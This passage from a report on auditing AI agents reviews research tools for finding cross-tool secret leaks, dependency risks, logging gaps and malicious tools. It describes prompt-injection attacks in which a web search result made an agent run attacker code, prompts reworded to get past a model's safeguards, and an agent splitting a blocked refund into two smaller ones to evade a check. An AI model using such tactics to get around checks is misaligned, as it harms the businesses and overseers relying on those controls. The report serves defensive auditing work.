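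Nian and colleagues call the scan's total of 617 a "conservative" lower bound on the security gaps in public agent code. This seems too strong, because the scanner misses some flaws but the total also includes an unknown number of false alarms, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The researchers acknowledge that they used their own group's tools and that independent replication would strengthen their case.

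### Two harmless tools that leak a token

A scanner that follows data only within one function cannot find a leak that runs through two tools. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to find such leaks. The paper illustrates the problem with a two-tool agent, shown here in simplified form.

```python
STATE = {"lang": "en"}

def get_news(topic):
    """Return headlines for a topic."""
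    STATE["token"] = os.getenv("NEWS_API_TOKEN")
    return ask_news_service(topic, key=STATE["token"])

def sync_prefs():
    """Sync the user's preferences."""
    send_to(PREFS_URL, STATE)
```

`get_news` needs an API token, which works like a password, to use the news service. It reads the token from the computer's settings and keeps a copy in `STATE`, a store it shares with `sync_prefs`. `sync_prefs` sends the contents of `STATE` to a service that saves the user's preferences.

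Each tool is reasonable alone, but if the model calls `get_news` and then `sync_prefs`, the preferences service receives the news token, which it doesn't need. Whoever runs that service could then use the news account. The token leaks whenever a user asks for the headlines and later saves a preference, even if there is no attacker and the model makes no mistake.

Other kinds of review can easily miss the leak. A framework review would not cover either function. A check of each tool's description against its own code, like the one by Shi and colleagues, would probably not flag either tool. A run-time test would reveal the leak only if the tester called the tools in the right order and examined what `sync_prefs` sent.

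### How ACaM traces the token

ACaM first builds a flow graph whose nodes are components and conduits. Components are pieces of code, such as a tool, a helper function or the main loop that calls the model. Conduits are the channels that carry data, such as files, databases, network requests and shared variables. The example has four conduits: the two network requests, `STATE` and the setting that holds the token. The graph shows that `get_news` writes to `STATE` and `sync_prefs` reads from it, but it does not yet show that the token takes this route.

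ACaM then labels each conduit PUBLIC, INTERNAL or SECRET, in ascending order of secrecy. The setting is SECRET because its name contains the word "token", `STATE` is INTERNAL by default, and the network requests are PUBLIC because attackers may be able to reach them.

Next, ACaM propagates the labels through the graph, analysing the code that writes to a conduit before the code that reads from it. `get_news` puts a SECRET value into `STATE`, so ACaM raises the label of `STATE` from INTERNAL to SECRET. When it reaches `sync_prefs`, it can detect that the tool reads a secret and sends it out. ACaM labels each entry in `STATE` separately, so the language preference is not labelled SECRET just because it is stored beside a token.

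ACaM also tracks untrusted data, such as text from a web page, separately from secret data. Untrusted text has the lowest secrecy label. If ACaM kept only one label for each value, combining that text with a secret would produce a SECRET value with no sign that part of it came from outside.

Finally, ACaM answers a fixed list of 19 questions about each component, such as whether it reads secrets, writes files or runs generated code. It can answer some from that component alone, but others depend on what another component does.

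| Question | Answer from the tool alone | Answer for the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does `get_news` read a secret? | Yes | Yes |
| Does `get_news` leak a secret directly? | No | No |
| Does `sync_prefs` read a secret? | No, unless `get_news` puts one in `STATE` | Yes |
| Does `sync_prefs` leak a secret? | No, unless `get_news` puts one in `STATE` | Yes |

ACaM repeats this step until no answer changes, then searches the graph for dangerous routes. In the example, it finds a route from the token's setting through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences service.

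### The language model and the UNKNOWN label

ACaM uses a language model for judgements that fixed rules cannot make, but limits what the model can change. The model may add conduits that the rules missed, and it may raise a secrecy label but not lower one. It also suggests extra questions about the agent, such as whether a secret could pass from one tool to another through shared state. When it answers questions about a component, it cannot change answers that ACaM has already established from the code.

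These limits do not cover every important answer. `get_news` sends a secret over the network, and the answer that it leaks nothing depends on the model classifying the token as a login credential for the news service. The same kind of request could send a token to an attacker. If the model classified that request as a normal login, ACaM could miss a direct leak, because no fact established from the code would contradict the classification.

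Nearly every answer starts as UNKNOWN and stays that way unless ACaM can determine it. Santra and colleagues chose this default so that code ACaM cannot analyse would not look safe. An auditor should investigate each remaining UNKNOWN by hand.

ACaM cannot determine which file a program will open if the program works out the file's name only as it runs. It labels such files INTERNAL, because labelling them all SECRET would produce too many false alarms. A tool that opens any file the model names could therefore read a password file without ACaM recording that the tool reads a secret. An auditor would have to look for such tools separately, even if the report has no UNKNOWN answers.

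### What the tests of ACaM measured

The researchers collected 43 agents from GitHub, with an average of about six tools each. They worked out the correct answers by hand for 24 test agents, made up of 10 of the originals and 14 altered copies of those 10. They added one or two hidden leaks to each copy but left the tools' descriptions unchanged.

ACaM scored a macro-F1 of 98.3% on the 19 questions across these 24 agents. F1 combines the share of reported answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the program finds, and the macro version gives each possible answer equal weight. Without its language model, ACaM scored 93.4%. Language models alone scored 81.4%, even when the researchers chose the best of 12 set-ups for each agent. Most of ACaM's accuracy therefore comes from conventional code analysis.

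The 98.3% is the average of 97.3% on the original agents and 99.3% on the altered copies. The lower figure is the better guide to results on ordinary code, though it comes from only ten agents.

A second test measured how well ACaM could reconstruct the added leaks. The researchers divided each leak into seven facts, including which secret it exposed, which functions the secret passed through and where it left the agent. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1, compared with 0.903 for the best baseline, a language model working alone. This is a difference of about half a fact per leak. The gap was much larger for the full route between source and sink, which the language models did not fully reconstruct 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. Semgrep and Pysa, another general-purpose scanner, scored below 0.35.

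This test provides less evidence about combinations of tools than the overall score suggests. Only 2 of the 14 altered agents had a leak that passed through shared state or a separate process, the type closest to the news example. The other 12 had more direct leaks, such as a tool that returned a secret to the model. ACaM scored 1.000 on both of the agents with indirect leaks, but one of the language models working alone also scored 1.000 on one of them.

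The researchers also knew what they had hidden, and real flaws may be harder to find. Zhang and colleagues' OpenClaw rules missed between a quarter and a third of the real, disclosed flaws they were tested on, though that test involved different programs and types of flaw.

ACaM also analysed all 43 agents without any added leaks. It reported 123 critical paths, of which 107 could let an attacker run code and 16 could expose credentials. The researchers checked by hand that each path exists in the code. They counted each combination of source and sink as a path, so a single flaw, such as an unsafe tool with several entry points, can account for several paths.

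A separate language model confirmed about 1,800 less serious paths, of which 1,692 were prompt injection through outside text. Any agent that reads web pages or emails is likely to have such a path, so this number is much less informative than the 123.

Santra and colleagues built working attacks for ten of the serious findings, across nine agents. In six of them, the researchers could run code of their choice. One agent had a Python interpreter tool that ran code inside the application without a sandbox, so a malicious web search result could make the agent run an attacker's program. From another agent, they retrieved other customers' records in two of four attempts. All ten attacks worked with a small model that had little safety training, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 once the researchers worded the prompts more subtly. They did not test stronger models. Two of the attacks did not depend on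 the model, because the harmful code ran when the agent started.

Six of the ten attacks relied at least partly on the extra questions that the language model had suggested. ACaM may be most useful for these questions, but its accuracy on them is the least certain. The researchers did not work out correct answers to them for their test agents, so the 98.3% does not cover them.

The analysis took an average of 57 seconds and cost 77 cents per agent, which is fast and cheap enough to repeat whenever a developer changes the code.

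### AgentFlow's dependency graphs

While ACaM analyses the inside of each tool, *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how developers use a framework to connect tools, agents, prompts and memory. The paper's program, AgentFlow, recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks or framework families, including LangChain with LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. It turns them into a dependency graph that records which parts belong together, which parts can call others and where data can pass.

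In one AgentFlow example, a research agent with a web search tool can hand its task to a second agent that can send email. The research agent's own tool list doesn't show that a request to it could result in an email, but AgentFlow's graph includes the handover and records that sending an email requires approval. An auditor could use such a graph to check whether every route to a sensitive tool passes through an approval step, which was difficult to tell from the settings in the refund examples. AgentFlow can also output the graph as an inventory of the agent's components.

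The researchers ran AgentFlow on 5,399 GitHub projects and found 238 (4.4%) in which text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool. In 129 of these projects, the tool could send data outside, and in 41 it could run commands or code.

They checked 100 of AgentFlow's reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, AgentFlow had found a real path for the data but overstated the danger of the tool at the end of it. For example, 13 of the tools only read local files. An auditor might reasonably disagree with some of these judgements, since reading files is serious if the computer holds payroll records.

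In a further check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report from AgentFlow, it had missed a risk in 9. The causes included custom functions that wrap commands, functions that wrap several tools, and tools that the program attaches only while it runs. AgentFlow therefore tends to miss code that developers add to a framework themselves. The 9% applies only to agents of this kind, and the miss rate for all risks would depend on how many of them the full collection contains.

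AgentFlow would probably miss the leak in the news example too, because `STATE` is an ordinary Python variable and AgentFlow looks mainly for shared memory that a developer creates through a framework. Wang, Hou and colleagues say their graphs do not replace analysis of the code inside tools, and suggest combining the two.

| | Agent Audit | ACaM | AgentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it recognises tools | 12 registration patterns | Registration patterns from five frameworks | 143 constructs, for tools and other parts, from five frameworks |
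| Where it follows data | Within one function | Between functions and tools, including through shared state | Between agents, prompts, memory and tools |
| What may happen to a tool it does not recognise | Its findings start with lower confidence | It becomes part of the main loop in the graph | It is missing from the graph |
| Agents or projects examined | 6 | 43 | 5,399 |

ACaM's entry in the third row follows from its design, which assigns any code outside a recognised tool to the main loop. ACaM would still analyse that code, but might not show that the model can call it. This could happen to the shell tool, because ACaM's list of recognised frameworks does not include AutoGen.

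ACaM and Agent Audit also treat sanitisers in opposite ways. ACaM records them but never lowers a label because of them, since whether a sanitiser makes data safe depends on where the data goes next. ACaM's approach is better for an auditor who wants to know the full action space, even though it may report paths that a developer has already made safe.

### What the source code leaves out

All three programs need the source code. The online shop could use ACaM to see what its agent sends to the courier's remote MCP server, but not what the courier does with it. Agent Audit can connect to a running server and check its tool descriptions without calling the tools, but this does not reveal the server's code.

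The programs are also designed mainly for Python. Agent Audit searches JavaScript and TypeScript files only for text patterns, and ACaM and AgentFlow do not analyse those languages. If a Python agent uses a local MCP server from npm, the auditor has the server's source code but cannot analyse it with either ACaM or AgentFlow.

ACaM does not cover code that changes itself after deployment or code deliberately made hard to analyse. Adding the expense skill would not change ACaM's results, because the skill contains no Python. AgentFlow's study excluded ready-made agents such as OpenClaw.

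Some of what determines an agent's abilities is not in its source code. One of the ten attacks in the ACaM study works only with version 2.5 or earlier of the agent framework DSPy, because later versions run Python code in a sandbox. Two copies of the same application could therefore have different action spaces if their owners installed different versions. A server setting that turns off AutoGen's container, or a browser that is already logged in to a company's payroll system, can also change what an agent can do without appearing in the code.

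ACaM's 19 questions also describe actions in technical terms. For the online shop, ACaM would report that both `issue_refund` and a parcel-tracking tool read a secret key and contact an outside service. None of the 19 questions covers whether a tool moves money. The language model might generate such a question, but an auditor could not rely on it to do so.

If the function's code sets no limit, even an auditor who asks about payments would not learn how much the agent could refund. They would have to check the key's permissions in the shop's account with the payment company.

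## Testing and recording the assembled agent while it runs

Running an agent can settle questions that reading its code can't. For example, a tester could ask the online shop's agent for a very large refund and see whether the payment company pays it. But the result applies only to the setup tested, and most published safety scores come from models tested without tools or surrounding software.

### Six models in four arrangements

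In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much such scores change when the same model runs inside a scaffold, the study's word for software that routes a model's inputs and outputs. Gringras tested six models as they were in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

The models answered up to 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for truthfulness. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed.

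Each model answered the questions in four arrangements:

- In the direct arrangement, the model received the question in a single call.
- In ReAct, the model could reason and call tools for up to five rounds. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text.
- In the critic arrangement, a second call to the same model reviewed the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first could then revise it once.
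- In map-reduce, the model split the question into smaller ones, separate calls answered those, and a final call combined the answers.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis publicly before collecting the data, though some details changed later. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

| Arrangement | Safe responses, all benchmarks | Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Non-sycophantic answers |
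|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% | 34.2% |

Only map-reduce had a large overall effect. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response in every 14. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras chose in advance for treating two arrangements as equivalent.

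The critic's average effect was small, so a developer who read only the average would miss two larger changes. On BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because checking for bias makes the model less likely to name anyone. On TruthfulQA, the critic raised the score by about four points.

The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with powerful tools. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with usable logs included a tool call, and none of the three tools could access anything outside the question.

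### How much of the loss came from the answer format

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which is a problem for map-reduce because the model usually leaves out the answer options when it splits a question into smaller ones. Gringras recorded the inputs to 150 map-reduce runs. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the smaller questions. The final call received the full question again and had to choose an option using answers that earlier calls had mostly written without seeing the options.

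A separate experiment measured the effect of question format by having five models answer 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 points higher on BBQ, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Part of each gap may come from the scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

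Map-reduce's scores fell on both TruthfulQA and BBQ, by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA. They should have risen if map-reduce had simply turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The loss may come instead from the final call, which has to match free-form answers to a fixed list, or from other details that disappear when the model splits the question.

Gringras tested the first explanation more directly by restoring the options to every call. Five models each answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Across the five, safe answers fell from 854 out of 1,000 in the direct arrangement to 681 under map-reduce, then rose to 784 with the options restored, recovering about 60% of the loss. Opus recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama recovered none.

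The 60% is only a rough estimate of the share of the loss caused by the format. The revised prompt also told the model to consider the options, which may have helped on its own, and the remaining 40% could have several causes. Gringras concludes that the experiments cannot cleanly separate the loss due to format from the loss due to reasoning.

The online shop's customers don't ask multiple-choice questions, so much of this loss might not occur there. But an agent that splits a complaint into smaller tasks could lose other details, such as an order number. In the recorded runs, key words from the developer's standing instructions reached every call that answered a smaller question, but the options in the user's message rarely did. An auditor can check for lost details by logging the input to each call, as Gringras recommends.

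### From one arrangement to another

Map-reduce changed sycophancy by only 0.4 points on average, but individual models changed much more. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama. A developer who chose the least sycophantic model from the direct scores would have picked Opus, which came third of five under map-reduce.

An auditor who finds a framework's name in a dependency file also can't reliably predict from it how the agent will perform. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras built two arrangements with LangChain. One reviewed answers for bias in several steps and lost 24 points. The other, a version of map-reduce that included the original question in every call, lost 4 points. The study's own map-reduce, which left the original question out of those calls, lost 28 points on the same 50 questions.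 The 4-point loss is only two answers and could easily be chance, but the two LangChain arrangements differ by ten answers.

The developer's prompts also affected accuracy. Another experiment kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points for each of the six models. The most forceful instructions lowered it for all of them, by 2.3 (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). Developers write such instructions in their own applications, so a framework review would not cover them.

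Claude Opus 4.6 wrote much of the software for the study and was also one of the models tested. Without its results, the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant.

A larger limitation for an auditor is that these benchmarks score answers to questions. No model in the main experiment could pay a refund or send an email, so the study shows that a scaffold can change what a model writes, but not how much it changes what an agent does. A bare model's score is a reasonable first guess at the average result in a simple scaffold, but a poor basis for approving one model in one application. A score from a different scaffold is not much better for that purpose.

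### Tools and permissions in the test

The outcomes of a test show only actions that were possible while it ran. Suppose the shop's tester uses a payment key that permits refunds of up to £50, while the deployed agent's key has no limit. The tester tries a hundred times to talk the agent into a £500 refund, and no money moves. The agent may have requested the refund every time and been refused by the payment company. With the deployed agent's key, the first request would have succeeded. The tester would discover this only by recording the agent's requests as well as their outcomes.

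Missing tools cause the same problem. If the courier's MCP server was not connected during the test, the agent could not have redirected a parcel, however persuasive the customer was. The test would also not show how the agent behaves with a tool that the courier added later or a skill that an employee installed.

Testing every tool separately would still leave their combinations untested. An agent with 12 tools has 132 ordered pairs of different tools, and the order can matter, as it did for the leaked news token. With longer sequences and different arguments, there are soon too many possible tests to run.

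The test's own instructions can also disable part of the agent. Gringras used a benchmark's restrictive instructions with another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model. In all ten cases with GPT-5.2, the instructions stopped the scaffold from working as intended. A tester who looked only at the scores could have taken them as a measure of the scaffold, even though it was barely operating.

A test environment may also contain more than the tester intended. If the tester copies the shop's settings and forgets to replace the live payment key, a test that checks for wrongful refunds could pay real money to real customers. The tester therefore has to check the credentials and network access before the run, even if the environment is described as isolated.

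The assembled agent is difficult to test exactly as deployed because the most realistic test would use its real accounts and permissions, and so could cause the harm it was meant to detect. A test account is safer, but the auditor has to list each way it differs from the real one.

### What an audit needs from the record

Records of the deployed agent avoid this difficulty because they show what it did with its real permissions. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, sets out five conditions that must hold before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. The table applies them to a customer's complaint that the shop's agent refunded the wrong order.

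| Condition | Question for the auditor | What the shop's record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The refund, including the order number and amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, approvals and handovers to other agents |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Every detail that a rule depends on, such as when an employee approved the refund |
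| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the customer's message through each agent to the refund function |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

It is easy to overlook whether a log covers every stage of a tool call, including blocked attempts. Suppose a check blocks an agent's refund request because the amount is too high, and the agent then makes two smaller requests that both succeed. A log of only successful calls would show two ordinary refunds, and an auditor would have no sign that the agent had found a way around the check.

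Policy checkability has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the auditor cannot decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, further entries cannot make the rule decidable. The agent logs without approvals or timestamps, described earlier, had this problem.

The researchers define four levels of evidence integrity. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change the record undetected. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so altering an entry breaks the links after it. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record. Signing an old log does not prove that it was accurate, because someone could have altered it before it was signed.

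The researchers argue that all five conditions are necessary but do not formally prove that the list is complete. They leave each organisation to decide how high its scores should be, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed agent against all five conditions.

### Counting the actions that a log misses

Nian and colleagues measure the first condition in two ways. One is the action coverage rate:

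action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded detail / all relevant actions

Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Suppose that in the version of the shop that combines two frameworks, the outer LangChain agent makes eight tool calls in a morning. One of them, `resolve_complaint`, leads the AutoGen agents to make twelve more, three of them refunds. If the shop logs only the LangChain agent's calls, the coverage rate is 8/20, or 0.4, however detailed those eight entries are.

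The other measure, record fidelity, is the share of necessary details recorded for each logged action, averaged over those actions. If LangChain's eight entries are complete, record fidelity is a perfect 1, even though the log omits all three refunds. Advertising only that score would be very misleading, even though the score is accurate.

The coverage rate can also be misleading, because an action counts as covered even if the log records only one detail of it. LangChain's log contains the AutoGen agents' final message, "I have refunded the late parcels." An auditor could reasonably count this as a partial record of the three refunds, which would raise coverage from 8/20 to 11/20, or 0.55. If the message supplies one of four necessary details about each refund, fidelity falls to (8 + 3 × 0.25)/11, or about 0.80. The product of the two scores is the average share of necessary details recorded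 across all twenty actions, and the message raises it only from 0.40 to 0.44. The product is therefore harder to inflate than either score alone.

All of these calculations require the auditor to know that there were twenty actions, and LangChain's log doesn't contain that number. Nian and colleagues recognise a similar problem with lifecycle coverage, since an approval missing from the log may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. For refunds and messages, the auditor could compare the log with the payment company's and email provider's records. Searches and lookups are harder to count this way because they may leave no trace outside the shop.

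The researchers also tested a way to recover information when logs are missing. It hides statistical signals in each agent's text, which an auditor with the key can use to estimate which agent wrote each passage. In ordinary conditions it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but this fell to 22% to 24% when the researchers removed all agent identities. That seems weak, since random guessing among the four to six agents in the tests would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, although the comparison methods scored no more than about 4%. Even perfect attribution would only show which agent wrote "I have refunded the late parcels", not how much it refunded.

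### Aegis and the cost of checking every call

A program that checks each tool call before it runs can also record it. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, which sits between the model's request for a tool and the code that runs the tool. Aegis checks the call's arguments against the organisation's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, arguments, output and time, and its own decision, in a signed log.

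Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks. In the reported tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice this, because a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

Aegis, like Agent Audit, comes from the researchers' own group, and the 48 attacks were a curated set. Aegis blocked all of them, but that result does not measure how well it would stop attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. The harmless calls included database lookups, file reads and text processing, so the false-alarm rate could be quite different for an agent that mainly pays refunds. Even at 1.2%, Aegis would wrongly stop about 12 calls a day for an agent that makes 1,000 harmless ones.

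The test supports the more modest claim that checking and recording every call need not slow an agent down much. Aegis would help the shop only where the developer had connected it. If it covered the LangChain agent but not the AutoGen agents, the record would be signed and tamper-evident, but its coverage rate would still be 0.4. If it covered both, each refund would have its own entry identifying the agent that requested it, but not necessarily the chain of agents and people behind the request, which Aegis records only in part.

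### What the code does after the call

Even a complete log of tool calls may omit what the tools' code did. In the earlier example of the leaked token, `sync_prefs` takes no arguments, so a check of its arguments would have nothing to examine. A log entry could correctly record the function's name, an empty list of arguments, the time and a successful result, even though the function sent a news service's token to the wrong company.

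The same gap exists when a tool has arguments. If an email tool secretly adds a second recipient, the log will show only the recipient the model requested. A signature on the log would prove that nobody had changed the entry, but the entry would still lack the second address.

Neither entry is complete under the definition of record fidelity, which counts the details needed to reconstruct an action's effect outside the agent. Those details would include the data that `sync_prefs` sent and the email's full list of recipients. But an auditor who does not know what the code does would not know that anything was missing. To find out, the auditor would need either the kind of code analysis described in the previous section or a record made below the level of tool calls.

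### ToolGuardian's system-call traces and mock runs

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a program that compares what a tool's developer claims with what the tool does. The program can use four kinds of evidence, each requiring more resources to collect than the last.

1. The tool's description gives its stated purpose.
2. A system-call trace records the requests that the tool makes to the operating system, such as opening a file, connecting to a network or starting another program.
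3. In mock execution, ToolGuardian runs the tool with sample inputs and substitutes for outside services. It records which data the tool reads, which requests it sends and what it changes.
4. Source analysis searches the tool's code for behaviour that did not occur in the mock run.

ToolGuardian then applies fixed logical rules to this evidence. Depending on the result, it rejects the tool, restricts it, admits it with a warning or admits it freely.

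System call traces and mock runs reveal different things. A trace of the shell tool `run_command` would list the other programs a command started, even if the log contained only the name of a script. For the email tool with a hidden recipient, a trace might show only a normal connection to the email provider, but a mock email service would receive the whole message, including the hidden address.

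The researchers tested ToolGuardian on 16 tools of the kind that MCP servers offer. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious versions of real open-source tools with the same descriptions as the originals.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected, out of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 |
| Descriptions and system calls | 5 | 0 |
| The same, with mock runs | 6 | 0 |
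| The same, with source analysis | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, which is unsurprising because the malicious versions kept the original descriptions. System-call traces cleared the harmless tools but caught no additional malicious ones. Mock runs caught one more. Source analysis caught another, but it also led the rules to reject two harmless tools. One of these controls a terminal, and its code can run commands and capture the screen. An auditor might well want to restrict such a tool even though it is not malicious.

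These differences depend on very few tools, so they are weak evidence of how often ToolGuardian would be right elsewhere. The number of rejections also doesn't reflect that, once system calls were part of the evidence, ToolGuardian admitted no harmless tool without restrictions. A developer would have to work out whether each restricted tool could still do its job.

Ravindran and Deochake also tested whether the rules could allow or block calls based on the context of a task. They used 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a sequence of calls. In one sequence, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is acceptable on its own, but the rules block the sequence because private records could end up on an outside service.

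The rules gave the intended answer in all 20 scenarios. The researchers note that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so this result mainly confirms that the program follows its specification. A test of the same policy written as ordinary code was more informative. When the researchers removed its rules about combinations, the code still judged all 12 single calls correctly but got only 4 of the 8 sequences right.

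Mock runs, like other tests, can reveal only the behavior they trigger. ToolGuardian could miss the leak in `sync_prefs` if the mock run did not call `get_news` first, and it could miss code that runs only with a particular input or setting. Source analysis may find such code.

ToolGuardian's decisions about live calls also depend on evidence collected earlier. An update like the one to postmark-mcp would make that evidence outdated. The shop would have to repeat the trace and mock run for every update, or keep tracing the tool while it serves customers.

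The researchers report that applying the logical rules took negligible time. Writing and checking the rules, including exceptions for legitimate tools, took more work. A version that used a language model to decide avoided some of that work, but it used an average of about 2,700 input and 590 output tokens for each live decision. Given the same evidence about the tools but without the detailed rules in its instructions, it judged only 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly.

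Traces and mock runs, like source-code analysis, can't show what happens to data after it reaches the courier's remote MCP server. An auditor would need the courier's own records to find out what it did with a customer's data.

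## Who documents and answers for the assembled agent

The online shop's agent depends on other outside parties besides the courier. One company trained the model, another published the framework, and the payment company enforces the limits on the key. The shop's developer wrote `issue_refund` and chose the settings. Each party can describe its own part, but only the shop knows which parts it has combined, and it may know little about how several of them work.

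The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025), a think tank, argues that agents shift much of the risk to deployment choices. Public documentation covers those choices poorly, even for well-known products.

### What the makers of 30 agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) records what companies disclose about 30 prominent agents. The team started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that the public could use without programming, that could work with little supervision, and that had a large audience or a major company behind them. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, on subjects such as its tools, its approval rules and its maker's safety tests.

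The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents. A second person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The entries describe the agents as of December 31, 2025.

The researchers found no information for 227 entries in the Index. Most of these gaps are in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries are empty, compared with about one in twelve in the rest of the Index.

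The companies behind 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety test results, and there is no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents have a system card (a maker's report on a product's risks and tests) that covers the agent and not just its model. They are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The makers of nine agents describe a sandbox or virtual machine, mostly for coding tools and browser agents. The makers of seven of the 13 business platforms offer optional safeguards but describe no sandbox.

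A safeguard may exist even when its field is empty. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "None", which marks a confirmed absence, from "None found", and some companies may test their agents thoroughly without publishing the results. But a customer deciding whether to connect one of these agents to a payment account would still have no published results to consult.

The Index also contains little information about agents like the shop's, because it excludes development frameworks and agents that companies build for internal use. For platforms where customers build their own agents, the researchers described the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. These entries are useful for choosing a platform, but they do not describe any particular customer's agent.

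### ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze

OpenAI makes ChatGPT Agent's model and scaffold and hosts the virtual computer the agent runs on. The user must approve sensitive steps such as a checkout. Because OpenAI controls all these parts, it can test them together, and its system card covers the agent's cyber capabilities and autonomy as well as the model's answers.

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relations, controls less of an agent built with Breeze. Its customers create agents by filling in templates and choosing permissions. HubSpot's software selects the model, always one of OpenAI's. Actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a customer record changes, can run without it. HubSpot reports that a security company tried to break into the system but publishes neither the methods nor the results.

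Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of Breeze and that its customers cannot inspect the model. An auditor of a Breeze agent would therefore need both HubSpot's documents and the customer's template, permissions and triggers. Reviewing only the platform would leave the same gap as reviewing only AutoGen.

Even OpenAI does not control everything its agent interacts with. The researchers found that all the companies had limited control over interactions with external tools, and 20 of the 30 agents support MCP. A system card that accurately describes an agent at release may not cover a tool that a user connects a week later.

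### A bill of materials for the refund tool

One way to document the assembled agent is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components. Companies already use such lists for ordinary software, recording each package's name, version, licence and source so they can quickly check whether they use a package with a newly discovered flaw. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) note in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* that these static lists do not capture what software does when it runs.

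An ordinary list for the shop might include the payment company's Python library. It would probably leave out `issue_refund`, which is part of the shop's own code. The list also has no field for an approval rule.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes a list that would also cover models, system prompts and tools. The sample entry for an MCP server gives its name, version, hash, permissions, signature and last audit date. Customers cannot hash a closed model's files, so the model's maker would issue a certificate identifying the version. The proposal is not yet a recognised standard.

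An entry for the refund tool also needs the credential, the approval rule and the log. A short version might look like this.

```yaml
tool: issue_refund
version: 1.0.0
code_hash: 4be1...
permissions:
  - refund an order to the card that paid for it
credential: payment key, refunds only
approval: an employee approves every call
log: order number, amount, approver, time
```

Suppose some customers' cards have expired, so the payment company cannot return their money. The developer changes the function to send the refund to the bank account in the customer's profile instead. In the comparison below, a minus marks a line from the old entry and a plus marks a line from the new one.

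```diff
  tool: issue_refund
- version: 1.0.0
+ version: 1.1.0
- code_hash: 4be1...
+ code_hash: c07d...
  permissions:
    - refund an order to the card that paid for it
+   - send money to the bank account in the customer's profile
- credential: payment key, refunds only
+ credential: payment key, refunds and bank transfers
  approval: an employee approves every call
  log: order number, amount, approver, time
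```

The comparison shows a new action that other checks could miss. The model's tool list is unchanged because the tool kept its name and parameters, and an ordinary software list would also be unchanged because the developer added no package.

The unchanged lines matter too, because they show that the log still has no field for the bank account and that the employee who approves the call sees only an order number and an amount. If a thief takes over a customer's profile and enters a different account, the employee could approve the refund without noticing. A reviewer who reads the whole entry could ask the developer to show the account to the employee and record it in the log.

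### AgentRiskBOM compared with a software list

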